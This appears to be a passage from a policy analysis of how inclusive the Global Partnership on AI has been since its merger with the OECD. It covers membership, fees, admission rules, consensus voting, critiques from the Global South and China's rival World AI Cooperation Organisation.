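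GPAI had been growing more diverse before 2024. Only two of its 14 founding countries (14%), India and Singapore, were outside the OECD. That share had risen to 21% by the time of the merger, which brought it back to 14%. Wyckoff's Brookings essay presents the six non-members as an addition to the OECD's AI work, and the merger did make that work more diverse.

Africa's position is the weakest. Senegal is still GPAI's only African member, although the African Union has 55 member states. By July 2025, 13 African countries had published AI strategies or draft policies, according to Okolo and Raji, so a lack of interest in governing AI can't fully explain why the 12 besides Senegal are not members.

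The two accessions have not helped much with this, since Malta and Saudi Arabia are both high-income countries. When ministers announced the merger, they promised to seek a diverse membership "with a particular focus on low and middle-income countries" (GPAI). Malta's Ministry for the Economy announced the first accession on 13 February (*Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, 2026), and the Saudi announcement followed eight days later.

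Saudi Arabia widens the partnership's reach as its first Arab member. The head of its data and AI authority said it wanted to extend the monitoring of AI risks to the Middle East, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026). It also hoped to help shape international standards and attract investment, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026). Its delegates attended their first Plenary as members in Paris in June 2026.

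### India's enlargement

India chaired GPAI during the last months of the negotiations and saw the merger as enlarging it. On the day the New Delhi meeting opened, Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024) reported that India's technology ministry had spent six months negotiating to bring OECD countries into GPAI and to give the Global South a larger role in AI regulation. India also wanted to gather various AI bodies under the GPAI name to stop them duplicating each other's work.

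On this account, the OECD's members joined GPAI, rather than GPAI joining the OECD. This view has some support, since the GPAI name survived and India stayed on as co-chair of the new Plenary. But the staff, the rules of procedure and the budget process all came from the OECD.

Firstpost gave two membership targets, nearly 44 countries "by early next year" and 65 by February. The dates almost coincide, so one of them may be a mistake. The article attributed its account of the talks only to government insiders. GPAI reached 44 immediately because the merger added 16 countries. It has since added two more and is still 19 short of 65.

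The article also described the enlargement as a way to reduce the dominance of EU countries, but the merger raised their share of GPAI's member countries from 43% to half. Malta's accession has kept it at half.

India could still achieve its larger aim. Every OECD country is now in GPAI, so almost all future growth has to come from outside the OECD. If GPAI reached 65 members and the OECD stayed at 38, non-OECD countries would make up 27 of the 65 (42%). India would then have the more inclusive body it wanted, but this depends on which countries apply and which ones the existing members accept.

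### Rights inside the partnership

The concept note promises members an "equal footing", with no "distinctions or disparities" between them in any part of the partnership's operation, including discussions, decisions, the work programme and the admission of members and observers (GPAI). Ministers repeated the promise in their July 2024 declaration. Senegal therefore has the same formal rights in the Plenary as the United States.

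Consensus makes those rights more valuable to a small group of countries. In a full vote under the old two-thirds rule, the five members from the Global South would have needed at least five allies to block a decision. Now any one of them can block one alone. This protects them from unwelcome decisions but does not ensure that their own proposals are adopted, because every other member can block those too.

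Membership has also become cheaper. Members used to pay 54,000 euros a year towards the old GPAI secretariat. Countries outside the OECD now pay 20,000, which is 63% less, while OECD countries contribute through the OECD's core budget. A country that already took part in the OECD's digital policy committee and its working party on AI pays only the GPAI fee.

This benefits governments with small AI budgets, but it also means that non-OECD members pay for very little of the work. Eight fees of 20,000 euros come to 160,000 euros a year, less than 5% of the 5 million dollars that Wyckoff considers the minimum for a new international body. The partnership could easily survive without their money, so they have little financial influence over it.

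Under the concept note, Secretariat posts would also be open to nationals of every member country, with selection on merit. This could matter because Secretariat staff draft the reports that governments discuss. In June 2024 the arrangements were still being prepared. Neither GPAI nor the OECD appears to have published how many people from non-OECD countries have since been hired.

Countries outside the OECD have shared in the leadership. India and Singapore have served as co-chairs, and the concept note named Serbia a co-chair for 2025. Of these, only India is counted in this report as part of the Global South. Cost may make it harder for poorer members to chair, since the chair normally pays for the ministers' meeting, although the note allows other arrangements.

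The Steering Group prepares the Plenary's decisions, and the first one reflected the membership quite closely. GPAI formed it from two existing committees with 15 countries between them. Two of the 15, India and Serbia, were outside the OECD. Three (Colombia, India and Mexico) were from the Global South, and none were African. The Plenary now chooses the group each year from members that want to take part.

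### Rules that the OECD controls

A country that wants to join must adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, show that it actively promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and have the capacity to nominate experts (OECD). It first contacts the Secretariat, which may invite it to fill in an application form. Every existing member must then agree. An accepted country formally joins by exchanging letters with the OECD.

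The requirement to nominate experts may be the hardest for the poorest countries to meet. Okolo and Raji describe universities without up-to-date courses or computing power, and researchers who leave for better-paid jobs abroad. A government in that position has good reason to want GPAI's help but may struggle to find experts to nominate. The human rights condition seems more flexible in practice, since members accepted Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy.

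Admission requires consensus, so any single member can keep an applicant out. Consensus protects developing countries that are already members but can also delay the entry of others. No rejection is on record, and it is unclear how many countries have applied. Egypt, Peru and Uruguay already adhere to the OECD's Recommendation, as Okolo and Raji note, but are not GPAI members, so a failure to adhere can't explain their absence.

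GPAI members had committed to the OECD principles before the merger. An annex to GPAI's earlier terms of reference copied the principles word for word, and members such as India had accepted it. But that annex was part of GPAI's own rules, which its members could in principle have changed. The merged partnership is based directly on the OECD's text, and the OECD Council, where India and Senegal have no seat, decides whether to revise it.

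Ministers based the partnership only on the OECD Recommendation, although UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence has a much wider membership behind it. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has 194 member states. In July 2024 ministers reaffirmed their commitment to both texts, but only the OECD's is a condition of joining.

The OECD also makes the final decision on the partnership's budget. If OECD governments decided to spend less on AI, countries outside the OECD could object in the Plenary but would have no part in that decision. There is no sign that this has happened. Still, these countries' equal footing within the partnership does not extend to some of the most important decisions about it, which are made outside it.

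### Joining late and writing the rules

Chinasa Okolo, founder of the Washington research organisation Technecultura, and Mubarak Raji, a Nigerian lawyer and doctoral student, make the most direct argument for judging such bodies by who writes their rules. In a January 2026 chapter, they argue that the EU's AI Act, GPAI's principles and the OECD AI Principles are gaining momentum "without the inclusion of most Global Majority countries".

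Critics fear that AI rules written in rich countries could fit poorly elsewhere, as may have happened with data protection. Many countries modelled their privacy laws on the EU's, and researchers have since questioned whether that model suits places with different economies, social norms and capacity for enforcement. Priorities may differ too. The African Union's AI strategy, for instance, pays particular attention to environmental harm and the loss of indigenous knowledge.

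Okolo and Raji do not think late invitations solve this. They argue that developing countries should have a significant role in originating agreements, instead of attending "on the sidelines" or signing texts that others have drafted.

The chapter treats GPAI and the OECD as sources of separate frameworks, and for its claim about exclusion it cites a 2023 work that predates the merger. The argument is therefore not about the merger, and it would have applied almost as well to the old GPAI as to the new one.

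The partnership nevertheless does poorly by their standard. Of the four Global Majority countries they list as OECD members, only Chile and Mexico belonged to the organisation when it adopted the principles in 2019. Colombia and Costa Rica joined later, and Brazil and Argentina adhered to the principles as non-members. All six have an equal say in new GPAI work, but a country that joins today must accept the principles as they stand.

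OECD staff see the problem differently. In the OECD's *From dialogue to delivery* (2026), Lucia Russo and three colleagues describe a year of meetings with governments in Southeast Asia, where Singapore is the only GPAI member. They conclude that "the real challenge is no longer defining principles but making them work in practice".

Part of that work was on the AI Policy Toolkit, which ministers had listed among GPAI's key projects in February 2026. The OECD held workshops in Bangkok in 2025 and 2026 to develop it with partner countries. Participants asked how they could adapt the toolkit to national conditions, how it could help ministries work together and which steps to take first.

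The toolkit is good evidence that non-members can influence GPAI's practical work. It also reaches governments that might never meet the conditions for joining. But Japan and the United Kingdom supported the programme, the OECD ran it, and the countries consulted had no vote on the result. Okolo and Raji could accept that the toolkit is useful but still object that it helps countries carry out principles they did not write.

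### Size, speed and the OECD's reputation

In August 2024, a few weeks after the merger, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) discussed who should host an annual scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. It compared the OECD with a network of national AI safety institutes and with the International Science Council, a non-governmental body that brings together scientific organisations. The paper came from a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Oxford University's AI governance programme.

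The authors rated the OECD "strong" on competence and "mixed" on independence, robustness against political disputes and global inclusiveness. They called limited inclusiveness its main weakness. They wrote that its small membership and "reputation as a club of rich nations" had hampered earlier attempts to extend its work to the rest of the world, citing the recent negotiations on a global tax treaty. They also doubted that China could take part as an equal.

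Pouget and colleagues counted the merger in the OECD's favour, noting that the organisation had "recently absorbed" GPAI, whose membership was broader and which India then chaired. They were judging the OECD as a host for one particular report and called their ratings initial indications. The paper is therefore evidence of the OECD's reputation rather than an assessment of GPAI. In the OECD's *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, Hadrien Pouget later listed GPAI's merger with the OECD's expert networks as one of several "moves in the right direction".

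The paper says the UN's wide membership gives its conclusions political legitimacy, but warns that a larger and more varied group works more slowly and finds it harder to agree on a clear purpose. It recommends a broad UN process that involves governments closely, alongside a faster scientific report from another body.

Wyckoff weighs the same trade-off but views the OECD more favourably. He argues in the Brookings essay that the merged GPAI is "diverse enough to avoid criticism that it lacks 'inclusivity'" and small enough to get things done. He says that inclusiveness should not be the only aim, and that GPAI's own growth showed that a body can become inclusive over time. He also points to the Friends of the Hiroshima Process, a group of 53 countries that includes Kenya and Nigeria and supports the G7's work on advanced AI.

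His argument about time was stronger in 2024 than it is now. GPAI gained 14 members in its first four years and only two in the more than two years since the merger. Some slowing was inevitable, because the merger brought in all the remaining OECD countries, the easiest candidates, at once. But no low- or middle-income country has joined since. The Friends of the Hiroshima Process don't make GPAI itself more inclusive either, because Kenya and Nigeria have no rights in GPAI.

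The claim about agility is harder to test. A body of 46 countries is smaller than the UN, but it needs all of them to agree, so it is not necessarily fast.

China has founded a rival body with a very different membership. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organisation, including 10 from Africa and 12 from Asia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Brazil and Serbia, both GPAI members, also signed. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that the number of founding members had risen to 38 by November.

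Ethiopia was among the first signatories. Its government said membership reflected a growing commitment to international cooperation on technology, according to *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The statement did not mention GPAI, and nothing shows that Ethiopia or any other founder chose the new organisation because it felt excluded from the OECD.

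The comparison weakens one possible defence of GPAI, that African governments lack the interest or capacity to join an international AI body, because ten of them signed up to the Chinese-led one on its first day. They joined as founders, which is closer to what Okolo and Raji ask for, but China proposed and hosts the organisation, and by November no other founder had ratified the agreement. Founding status may give its members no more influence over China than equal footing gives Senegal over the OECD.
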